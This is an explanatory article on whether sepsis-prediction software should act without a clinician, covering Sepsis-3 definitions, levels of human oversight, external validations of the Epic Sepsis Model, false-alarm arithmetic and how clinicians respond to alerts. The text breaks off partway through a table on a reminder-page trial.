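# Human oversight and autonomy in clinical AI: when a system should act without waiting for a clinician

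## Sepsis, warning software and degrees of automation

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patients' data to help predict, diagnose or treat illness. One of its most established uses in hospitals is the early-warning system, a program that repeatedly scores patients' risk of deterioration from their records and warns staff when a score passes a threshold. A typical program only issues the warning, and a nurse or doctor does everything that follows. Human oversight concerns who has to approve what a system does and who can stop it, including whether software should ever order a test or start a treatment before a clinician has agreed.

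Sepsis is a useful condition for working out when a system should act without waiting for a clinician. It is a medical emergency, so waiting can harm the patient, but it is also hard to diagnose, so a system that acts alone risks acting on a wrong diagnosis.

### Sepsis and septic shock

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) provides the current definition, which limits the term to cases where the resulting organ dysfunction threatens life. A patient with pneumonia and a fever does not yet have sepsis, but probably does if their kidneys have begun to fail and their platelet count is dropping.

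Doctors measure organ dysfunction with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives zero to four points for each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A rise of two or more points because of an infection counts as sepsis, and more than 10% of patients with sepsis die in hospital. In septic shock, the most severe form, patients who have received enough fluid still need vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg, and their blood contains more than 2 mmol/L of lactate, which builds up when tissues are under stress. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

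Sepsis is also common, with about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline for adults (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026).

### Why doctors miss it, and why they over-call it

No single test can determine whether a patient has sepsis. Doctors infer it from a cluster of signs in someone who may have an infection, and nearly all of those signs can have other causes. Severe injury or an inflamed pancreas, for example, can cause much the same reaction in the body without an infection.

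Simple criteria can raise many false alarms and still miss cases of sepsis, as an older rule shows. From 1991, doctors looked for at least two of four signs of inflammation: abnormal temperature, fast heart rate, fast breathing and abnormal white cell count. As Singer and colleagues point out, many hospital patients meet that rule without ever developing an infection. Among patients admitted to intensive care in Australia and New Zealand with an infection and a newly failing organ, one in eight did not meet it. Organ damage can also stay hidden for a while. A failing kidney, for example, may show up only in a blood test that somebody has to think of ordering.

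Laboratory tests are of limited help in diagnosing sepsis. Prescott and colleagues report that doctors eventually identify a microbe in 60–70% of patients with sepsis, but that blood cultures, the standard way of looking for one, come back positive in only about 10–20%. Of the patients whom doctors start treating for sepsis, some 10–30% turn out to have had something other than a bacterial infection. Not all of these decisions are errors, since a doctor who waits for certainty will sometimes wait too long. But even experienced clinicians with every test available start treatment for a fair number of patients who did not need it. Software is also hard to grade, because no test can establish for certain which patients had sepsis.

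### What the first hours of treatment consist of

The first steps are to measure blood lactate and take blood cultures. Staff should ideally take the cultures before the first dose of antibiotics, because the drug can kill the bacteria the cultures are meant to detect. Prescott and colleagues cite a study of 325 patients with low blood pressure or high lactate, in which cultures were positive in 31.4% before antibiotics and in 19.4% a little over an hour after. The guideline panel still advises against delaying antibiotics to get a culture, especially when the patient's blood pressure is low.

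How soon antibiotics should start depends on how sure the clinician is that the patient has sepsis and whether the patient may be in shock. The panel sorts patients into definite, probable, possible and unlikely sepsis. If the patient may be in septic shock, or if sepsis is the most likely explanation, antibiotics should start at once, ideally within an hour. If sepsis is possible but another diagnosis is also likely, and there is no shock, the panel suggests looking for the cause quickly and giving antibiotics within three hours if concern about sepsis persists. If infection looks unlikely and there is no shock, the panel suggests holding off on antibiotics and continuing to monitor the patient.

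Patients whose tissues are short of blood flow next receive at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight over the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. The panel says clinicians should consider the patient's condition when choosing the volume, and should keep reassessing to avoid giving too little or too much. If blood pressure stays low, clinicians give vasopressors. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary of the same recommendations, lists norepinephrine as the first choice. The initial target is a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg, or 60–65 for patients aged 65 and over.

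Two things make these recommendations less suited to automation than their step-by-step form suggests. The timing of antibiotics depends on whether sepsis is probable or only possible, which the panel expects a clinician to judge from the history, examination and test results together. The panel also rates the certainty of the evidence as low for the fluid volume and very low for each antibiotic deadline. A program that enforced the deadlines to the minute would treat them more rigidly than the panel does.

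### From data to treatment, link by link

Treating a patient with sepsis involves a series of steps, from detecting a change in the body to giving an intravenous drug. Engineers have long asked which steps in a process a machine should take over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that can be automated into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees. Applied to sepsis care, the scheme looks roughly like this.

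| Link | What happens | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | Monitors, laboratory machines and nurses feed the electronic record | Acquiring |
| Risk score | A program turns the data into a number | Analysing |
| Alert | The number passes a threshold and a message goes to staff | Analysing, with a small decision built in |
| Bedside assessment | A clinician examines the patient and asks what explains the picture | Acquiring and analysing, by a person |
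| Order | Someone chooses a test, or a drug and its dose | Deciding |
| Treatment given | A nurse or a pump delivers it | Acting |
| Monitoring | Staff repeat the measurements, then continue, change or stop | Acquiring again, and back round |

The steps in sepsis care can be automated separately. An ordinary infusion pump automates only the action, since it delivers a dose that a doctor chose. Warning software automates only the scoring. A program that recommends a dose automates part of the decision, but it does not act as long as a doctor must enter the order. A hospital could let software order a lactate test by itself and still require a doctor's signature for antibiotics. Whether sepsis care should be autonomous therefore has to be decided for each step. The criteria that Parasuraman and colleagues would have designers weigh include the reliability of the automation and the consequences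 of a mistake, which are larger for the later steps.

The bedside assessment differs from the other entries in the table because the clinician not only checks the software's conclusion but also collects information that the record may not hold. The guideline panel lists mottled skin, an ashen look and an altered mental state among the signs of unstable shock, and wants clinicians to identify it by physical examination. Software that goes straight from score to order skips the clinician's review and also acts on less data.

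Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination. When a ward introduces an alert, for example, someone now has to receive it, find the right doctor and explain a number that neither of them calculated.

### One patient at 3 a.m.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when something is wrong. To intervene, a person must understand that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Three arrangements differ in how much understanding and control they give the clinician, and when.

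In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 3 a.m. her heart rate is up, her blood pressure is down, and the software scores her above its threshold for sepsis.

With a **human in the loop**, the system proposes an action and a clinician must approve it before it happens. For example, the software drafts orders for lactate, blood cultures and an antibiotic, and pages the doctor on call. If she is busy with another patient until 3.40, the orders wait until then. She can sign, change or reject them. If she doesn't notice them, the effect is the same as if she had rejected them.

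With a **human on the loop**, the system acts while a clinician watches and can stop or reverse it. The orders take effect at 3 a.m., the nurse draws the blood and starts the antibiotic, and the doctor gets a notice with a button to cancel. If she does nothing, the treatment continues. If she sees the notice at 3.40 and remembers that the patient has a bad reaction to that drug, she can stop the infusion, but the patient will already have received some of it.

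Under **full autonomy**, the system acts and no clinician has the job of approving or watching the patient's case. The doctor reads about the treatment in the chart on the morning round, after it has started. A passing nurse could switch off the pump, but nobody has assigned the nurse to check whether that is needed. On a ward, a nurse usually has to give the drug, so the decision can be fully automatic even though a person carries it out. A nurse who thinks an order is wrong may well object, which is a real but informal safeguard.

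People can still supervise software that is fully autonomous in this sense. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study the system's behaviour over many cases and then retrain or redesign it. For example, a hospital could audit an autonomous sepsis program every month and catch a drift in its accuracy, which would help later patients but not the woman on the surgical ward.

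These terms are used more loosely elsewhere. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) apply "human in the loop" to any active human involvement in a system's decisions, and add a third category, "human in command", where people keep ultimate authority over the system. They propose matching oversight to risk, with people supervising low-risk systems from a distance but staying in the loop for clinical decision support. They concede that review takes time and may get in the way in a medical emergency. This matters for sepsis, where a wrong treatment can harm the patient and so can a delay in giving the right one. A hospital therefore can't decide whether the software should wait for a clinician just from knowing that the stakes are high.

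### Counting right and wrong flags

How much any of these arrangements can safely leave to software depends partly on how often the software is right, and "right" can mean several things. Suppose, using invented numbers for simplicity, that a program scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Has sepsis | Does not have sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
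| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

**Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

People are often surprised that the positive predictive value is so low when the program's sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. It is low because patients without sepsis far outnumber those with it, so even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. The value falls further when the condition is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 of them along with 99 others, and its positive predictive value would be about 7%. A score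 based on routine vital signs had a similarly low positive predictive value of 6.5% in a study of more than 221,000 ambulance records that Prescott and colleagues cite, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 82%.

Software that rescores patients every few minutes can flag the same person many times. Its positive predictive value then depends on whether it is calculated per alert or per patient, and a hospital needs to know which figure a vendor is quoting.

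If the program only warns, the 95 false flags in the table lead to 95 trips to a bedside, but if it starts antibiotics by itself, 95 people receive drugs for an illness they do not have. Acting automatically would not help the 10 patients the program missed, because it did not flag them.

### Where practice stands

The sepsis software that hospitals routinely use warns people. In line with this, the 2026 guideline panel suggests that hospitals adopt a "code sepsis" protocol, in which a clinician or an automated algorithm can raise the alarm and a team comes to the bedside to assess and treat the patient. The panel makes no recommendation on AI as a screening tool and leaves the matter to future comparative studies.

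Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, review sepsis tools. Two are alerting systems: the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System at Johns Hopkins, and the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model, which did poorly when outside researchers checked its accuracy. A third, the "AI Clinician", goes beyond alerts and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor, based on what it learned from old intensive-care records. At the time of the review, no prospective trial had confirmed its value.

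Hadweh and colleagues mention no hospital in which software starts antibiotics or fluids for sepsis by itself. This is weak evidence that none exists, because they surveyed the technology and did not count how many hospitals allow each degree of automation. A hospital might also come close to automatic treatment without new technology, by attaching a risk score to a standing order, which doctors sign in advance for every patient who meets stated criteria.

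## How a risk score becomes an alert, and how often it is wrong

The Epic Sepsis Model may be the most widely used prediction software in medicine. Epic Systems, an American company, includes it in the electronic health record software it sells to hospitals. Outside researchers have tested both versions of the model on hundreds of thousands of patients. Their results give a fair idea of how far a hospital could rely on a score that no clinician checks.

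### From record to alert

About every 15 minutes, the model calculates a score from 0 to 100 using the latest data in each patient's record. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. According to Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, its roughly 50 inputs include laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and other illnesses. Version 2, which Epic released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Hospitals can retrain version 2 on their own patients' records.

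A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but the score is not a probability, so a patient who scores 60 does not have a 60% chance of sepsis. Each hospital therefore has to choose the score at which staff get an alert. For version 1, Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but raises more false alarms.

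A score above the threshold may still take a while to reach anyone. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes the alert at two emergency departments in Houston as a pop-up that appears when a doctor or nurse opens the patient's chart, so nobody sees it until then.

### Version 1 and the doctors' own suspicions

Version 1 performed poorly in its first large outside test, reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. With the threshold at 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors gave prompt antibiotics to all but 183 of the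 843 patients it caught anyway, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

Researchers usually summarize such a model's performance with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, but the Michigan test found 0.63. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and got 0.65.

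Part of the gap comes from how Epic built the model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model was therefore built to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

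Antibiotics were also among the inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders an antibiotic. The order enters the record, the score rises at the next update, and the doctor gets an alert about a patient she is already treating. The alert still counts as a correct prediction. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the data used to predict it.

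*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by evaluating version 1 three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
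| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before a clinician ordered any sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the criteria. Before that order, when a warning would have been most useful, the model did no better than chance.

Leakage may not explain the whole drop, since the record also contains less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Version 1's AUROC fell further, which is consistent with the idea that it relied on the orders, but the team presents the role of antibiotics only as a hypothesis.

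The Houston data support the same conclusion. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time to onset was zero minutes. Software that started treatment based on version 1's alerts would often have duplicated a doctor's orders.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022, the year after the Michigan test. Version 2 uses the Sepsis-3 definition, which Epic points out did not exist when it developed version 1 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

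Those adoption figures come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of version 2 so far. The study covered 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had tuned the model to their own patients. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then counted the false alarms at that score.

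| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value per prediction, next 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
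| Median lead time over clinicians' recognition | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |

The team ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and version 2 outperformed it at every site and every threshold. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. But at least 74% of the encounters that version 2 flagged did not involve sepsis.

The thresholds also differ a great deal, so a hospital can't safely copy another's, even for the same software. Michigan had to set its threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have had more false alarms at 14.

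Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs better when patients arrive with sepsis than when they develop it in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan, which treats many complicated patients referred from elsewhere. Version 1's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Patel and colleagues obtained results from the study's researchers, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common.

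The sensitivity of 60% excludes some patients with sepsis. The model is unreliable in the first hour of a visit without a blood count, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no count available. That removed 10% of cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's sensitivity at the same threshold is about 42%. Some of them may have been very ill on arrival, and a program acting alone would have had no reliable score for them.

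### How much warning it gives

The lead times in the table run from the alert to the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, meaning an order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. They cover only patients whom the model correctly flagged. The medians range from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, which could be useful in an illness where the guideline sometimes recommends antibiotics within one hour, but lead times vary widely between patients. At OHSU, the alert came no earlier than the first such order for at least a quarter of the correctly flagged patients.

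An order is also only a rough guide to what a doctor is thinking, since she may worry about a patient for some time before ordering anything, and may already be examining him when the score crosses the threshold. Staff at all four sites saw version 2's alerts during the study, so some alerts may have prompted the orders they were timed against. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could also have made the model look more accurate, because they counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. They found no rise in the rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2, which is somewhat reassuring.

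A silent-mode study avoids the problem, since staff cannot react to scores they never see. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 this way for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they discarded scores that came after an order for cultures or antibiotics, so version 2 seems to have largely avoided version 1's worst fault. When they discarded scores after the first lactate order, the AUROC dropped to 0.75. This is still well above chance, but the drop suggests that the model does less well before anyone has thought to order the test.

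At a threshold of 9, which balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of the sepsis cases, a median of 3.4 hours before onset. It flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11.4% of those flags were correct. This positive predictive value depends on the definition of sepsis. It was 6.8% when Dutta and colleagues used the definition from American hospital quality reporting, and 5.9% when they used the one from national surveillance.

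### Why most alerts are false

Version 2 ranks patients well, but most of its alerts are false because sepsis is rare. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran it silently during 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, using a threshold of 25 and without tuning it to local patients. They report the results in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

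Sepsis occurred in 1,049 stays, or 3.3%. The model's sensitivity was 62%, so it flagged 650 of them. Its specificity was 87.6%, so it also wrongly flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 stays without sepsis, or about 3,830. Sepsis was therefore present in 650 of roughly 4,480 flagged stays, a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

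It also shows which improvements would help most. If the Tufts model caught every case of sepsis but raised as many false alarms as before, its positive predictive value would rise only to about 22%. For half of its alerts to be correct at its present sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 98%. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 29 to one, so a small change in the false alarm rate affects the positive predictive value more than a large change in sensitivity.

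The same arithmetic explains why, in the four-site results, a smaller share of flags were right at MetroHealth (20%) than at OHSU (26%), even though MetroHealth had a better AUROC and a higher specificity. Sepsis was more than three times as common at OHSU. If a vendor quotes only an AUROC, a hospital therefore can't tell how many of its alerts will be false.

Programs that predict other rare events have this problem too. The Epic Deterioration Index is used to identify ward patients who may soon need intensive care or die, and Patel and colleagues put its pooled AUROC at 0.79. In one study they include, 6% of alerts were correct at a threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients. At a higher threshold, 14% were correct, but only 24% of the deteriorating patients were caught. Wong and colleagues note that some research-led sepsis systems, including TREWS and COMPOSER, have higher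 reported AUROCs than Epic's sepsis model, but they describe a heavy load of alerts as a known limitation of all sepsis prediction models.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

The 14.5% at Tufts is based on one prediction per stay, but the model made a new one every 15 minutes, so Tuttle and colleagues also evaluated it hour by hour. For every hour of a stay after the first two, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. Measured this way, the positive predictive value was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

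Some of the fall comes from predicting sepsis within a short window instead of over a whole stay. A patient may have a 3.3% chance of developing sepsis at some point in a stay, but the chance that it will begin in a given eight-hour window is usually much smaller. In the four-site study, staff at Michigan would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, 35 for one within 12 hours, and eight for one at any point in the stay.

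Counting by stay also makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues looked only at the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms did not count. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay, but those stays were too short to leave much time for a false alarm. Their median length was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

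The AUROC of 0.62 probably underestimates how well the model performs at hospitals that tune it. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for predictions over eight hours with a locally trained version, and the four-site study found 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours. The studies also used different methods, and Tufts is a single regional system. The low positive predictive value is better supported, because the four-site study found 2% to 4% over four hours.

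The figure per encounter is useful to a hospital that wants to list patients for closer observation during their stay. For a nurse who has just received an alert and wants to know whether sepsis is about to begin, the figure per prediction is a closer guide.

### Silencing repeat alerts

Hospitals rarely let software repeat an alert every 15 minutes, because staff who get many false alarms tend to stop responding. A common solution is to silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found in a simulation that an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alerts. They recommend that hospitals use some form of silencing, but add that it can't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

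Suppressing repeat alerts can also hide an important one. Suppose a man arrives at 8 a.m. with a fast heart rate, and his score passes the threshold and triggers an alert. A nurse examines him and finds that he is in pain but has no sign of infection. At 1 p.m. he develops a fever and his blood pressure starts to fall. His score passes the threshold again, but the software will not send another alert about him until 4 p.m.

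This may happen fairly often, because people who eventually develop sepsis tend to be ill in other ways first, and the model flags many of them early. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced further alerts for eight hours after each one in the Tufts data, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. The result comes from a simulation in one preprint, in which every alert started the silence regardless of what a nurse found at the bedside. A hospital could use a shorter silence, or allow a new alert during it if the score rises sharply. The mechanism is plausible, though, so a hospital should test the alerts its staff will receive as well as the scores behind them.

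### If every alert started treatment

If the Tufts hospitals had let version 2 start antibiotics for every patient who reached a score of 25, about 3,830 patients without sepsis would have received them during the 77-day study, or about 50 a day across three hospitals. The program would also have treated 650 patients with sepsis, typically about two hours before onset. The other 399 patients with sepsis would still have depended on a doctor or nurse to notice them.

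Doctors also start treatment that turns out to be unnecessary, but far less often, in 10–30% of cases according to the guideline panel. The comparison is inexact because some of the patients the software wrongly flagged probably had an infection that needed antibiotics but had not damaged their organs. Automatic treatment would therefore be unnecessary less often than the raw numbers suggest, though probably still more often than treatment started by doctors.

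Raising the threshold would reduce the number of people treated needlessly, but Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which the positive predictive value exceeded 50%, even among very high scores that few patients reached. If a program at their hospitals had treated patients on the score alone, it would have treated at least half of those patients needlessly at any threshold. They warn that acting on scores alone, at thresholds low enough to catch most cases, would overtreat most of the patients flagged.

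Some of the correct flags would also come too early for treatment. At OHSU, a quarter of them came more than 81 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. An antibiotic started that early might target an infection the patient did not yet have.

This rate of false alarms is much easier to accept when the alert prompts a blood test. At the threshold of 9, Dutta and colleagues would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Nine lactate tests per case is a lot, but each is a small burden on the patient compared with a course of antibiotics or two litres of fluid. This fits the team's own weighing of true alerts against false ones, in which the model brought a net benefit only where a false positive did little harm.

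Automatic treatment would also make the software harder to check. In these studies, a patient counts as having sepsis if organ function has worsened and someone has ordered a culture and given antibiotics. A program that ordered the culture and antibiotics would meet half of that definition for every patient it flagged. A flagged patient whose kidneys were failing for another reason could then count as a correct prediction, and the positive predictive value would rise without the model getting any better. To find out how often the program was right, doctors would have to review the charts of the patients it had treated.

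## What clinicians do when an alert fires

A sepsis alert helps a patient only if someone reads it, checks on the patient and starts any treatment needed. When hospitals study their sepsis alerts, they often find that few lead to a prompt test or drug. Staff may be neglecting the alerts, or they may be right to disregard warnings that are mostly false. Software that acted on its own score would remove both the neglect and the good judgement, so it matters how common each is.

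### From the screen to the bedside

At Penn State's hospital in Hershey, Pennsylvania, the sepsis alert is a pop-up that appears whenever a doctor opens the chart of an adult who meets the criteria. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) describes three ways the doctor can respond. She can continue to the chart without acting on the alert. She can open a "sepsis advisor", which shows recent tests and allergies and lets her order antibiotics and fluids. Or she can select a reason why the patient needs no sepsis treatment, such as recent surgery. Selecting a reason silences the alert for a while, but the pop-up does not show this, and 45% of the trainee doctors who knew of the alert were unaware of the ways to suppress it.

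Other hospitals also send the alert to a nurse. According to *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, the usual practice in the intensive care unit of the Mayo Clinic in Jacksonville, Florida, is to show a yellow triangle in the record and page a nursing team leader. The leader decides whether to call the rapid response team, which goes to patients who are getting worse. In SCREEN, a trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, the alert appeared in the record and on a device that the ward's charge nurse carried. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the nurse notifies the physician, who assesses the patient.

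Clinicians have to respond to a pop-up, but they can do so without assessing the patient. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (Khan and Schnipper, 2026) cites an American health system where pop-ups of all kinds appeared 53,106 times a month on the wards and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That averages just under five seconds each, which is enough time to close a pop-up but not to examine a patient. Many hospitals don't require staff to do anything more. For example, at the hospitals in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, a comparison of several sepsis scores, staff did not have to act on a positive screen.

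Delays occur at several points. A pop-up in the chart goes unseen until someone opens the chart, and a nurse who gets the alert first has to find a doctor. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, interviewed 22 staff at three English hospital trusts, and several of them blamed heavy workloads for delays in acting on alerts. They also said that colleagues sometimes enter observations and treatments in the record after the fact. Late entry makes some responses look slower than they were, and it can delay the alert itself because the software cannot react to a blood pressure reading until someone enters it.

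### Unseen, dismissed, assessed or acted on

When a woman on the surgical ward has a score that crosses the threshold at 3 a.m., the doctor on call may never open her chart and so never see the alert. The doctor may also see the alert and dismiss it, or go to the bedside, find that the patient is in pain but has no sign of infection, and order nothing. Or the doctor might order tests and treatment.

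When a clinician responds to an alert, only an order leaves a clear trace in the record. If she assesses the patient carefully but orders nothing, the record can look the same as if she had neglected the patient. A dismissed alert is also hard to interpret, because she may have already examined the patient and started antibiotics, or she may have closed the alert unread after many others that night.

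Doctors may dismiss an alert and still follow it up. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, and in 650 of those overrides the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may not have done so, but the 60% override rate doesn't mean that doctors ignored 60% of the warnings.

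The response rate also depends on which action researchers count as a response. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* covers 659 children who had a sepsis alert on admission. Staff took blood cultures from 80% of them and measured lactate in 20%, but formally managed only 8% as having sepsis.

### Blood cultures in a Sydney hospital

*Blood Culture Ordering After Sepsis Alerts and Subsequent Patient Outcomes*, by Li, Rathnayake and colleagues, reports a much lower figure from a 570-bed teaching hospital in Sydney. The study used hospital records from December 2014 to June 2016 to measure how often an alert led to a blood culture. It excluded patients who had a culture before the alert, which removed many of those whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis.

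Clinicians ordered a culture for 679 (16.6%) of the 4,092 remaining patients after their first alert. Half of these orders came more than 15.3 hours after the alert, and a quarter came more than 70 hours after it. Only 5.7% of all the alerted patients had a culture ordered within six hours. An order placed three days after an alert probably had little to do with it, so the 16.6% may overstate how often clinicians responded to the alerts.

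The diagnoses that patients eventually received give some idea of whether staff were right.

| | Diagnosed with sepsis | Not diagnosed with sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture ordered after the alert | 220 | 459 | 679 |
| No culture ordered | 257 | 3,156 | 3,413 |
| Total | 477 | 3,615 | 4,092 |

More than 90% of the patients who had no culture after the alert were never diagnosed with sepsis, so the lack of a response was probably reasonable for most of them. But 257 of the patients without a culture were diagnosed with sepsis. They make up more than half of the sepsis cases in the table, and 36 of them died in hospital.

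Both groups may include misclassified patients. The diagnoses come from hospital codes, and a doctor who never orders a culture is less likely to record sepsis, so the 3,156 may include missed cases. Some of the 257 may have developed sepsis days after a false alert. Li and colleagues also had no data on antibiotics, so they could not tell whether doctors had treated these patients promptly without taking a culture.

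### When the doctor already agrees

Care can be delayed even when doctors don't doubt the alert. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston has had a sepsis pop-up since 2017, but it offers no further help once a doctor accepts or declines it, according to the trial registration *Effect of Automated Real-time Feedback on Early Sepsis Care* (2020). The hospital therefore tested whether reminders would help doctors who had agreed that a patient probably had sepsis.

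*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* (Leisman, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a trial of reminder pages for sepsis care. Patients entered the trial when a clinician acknowledged the pop-up and indicated that sepsis was likely. Software then tracked whether staff had completed the three-hour bundle, the set of early steps on which American hospitals are graded: a lactate measurement, blood cultures before antibiotics, the antibiotics, and a second lactate if the first was high. If a step was missing within an hour of its deadline, the software generated a reminder page. For a year, the hospital alternated weekly between sending these pages to the responsible clinician and withholding them.

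Of the 3,269 patients enrolled, 1,377 had a step missing close to the deadline. The trial compared those whose doctors were paged with those whose doctors were not.

| | Page sent (670 patients) | Page withheld (707 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| All steps ordered on time | 29.6% | 21.1% |
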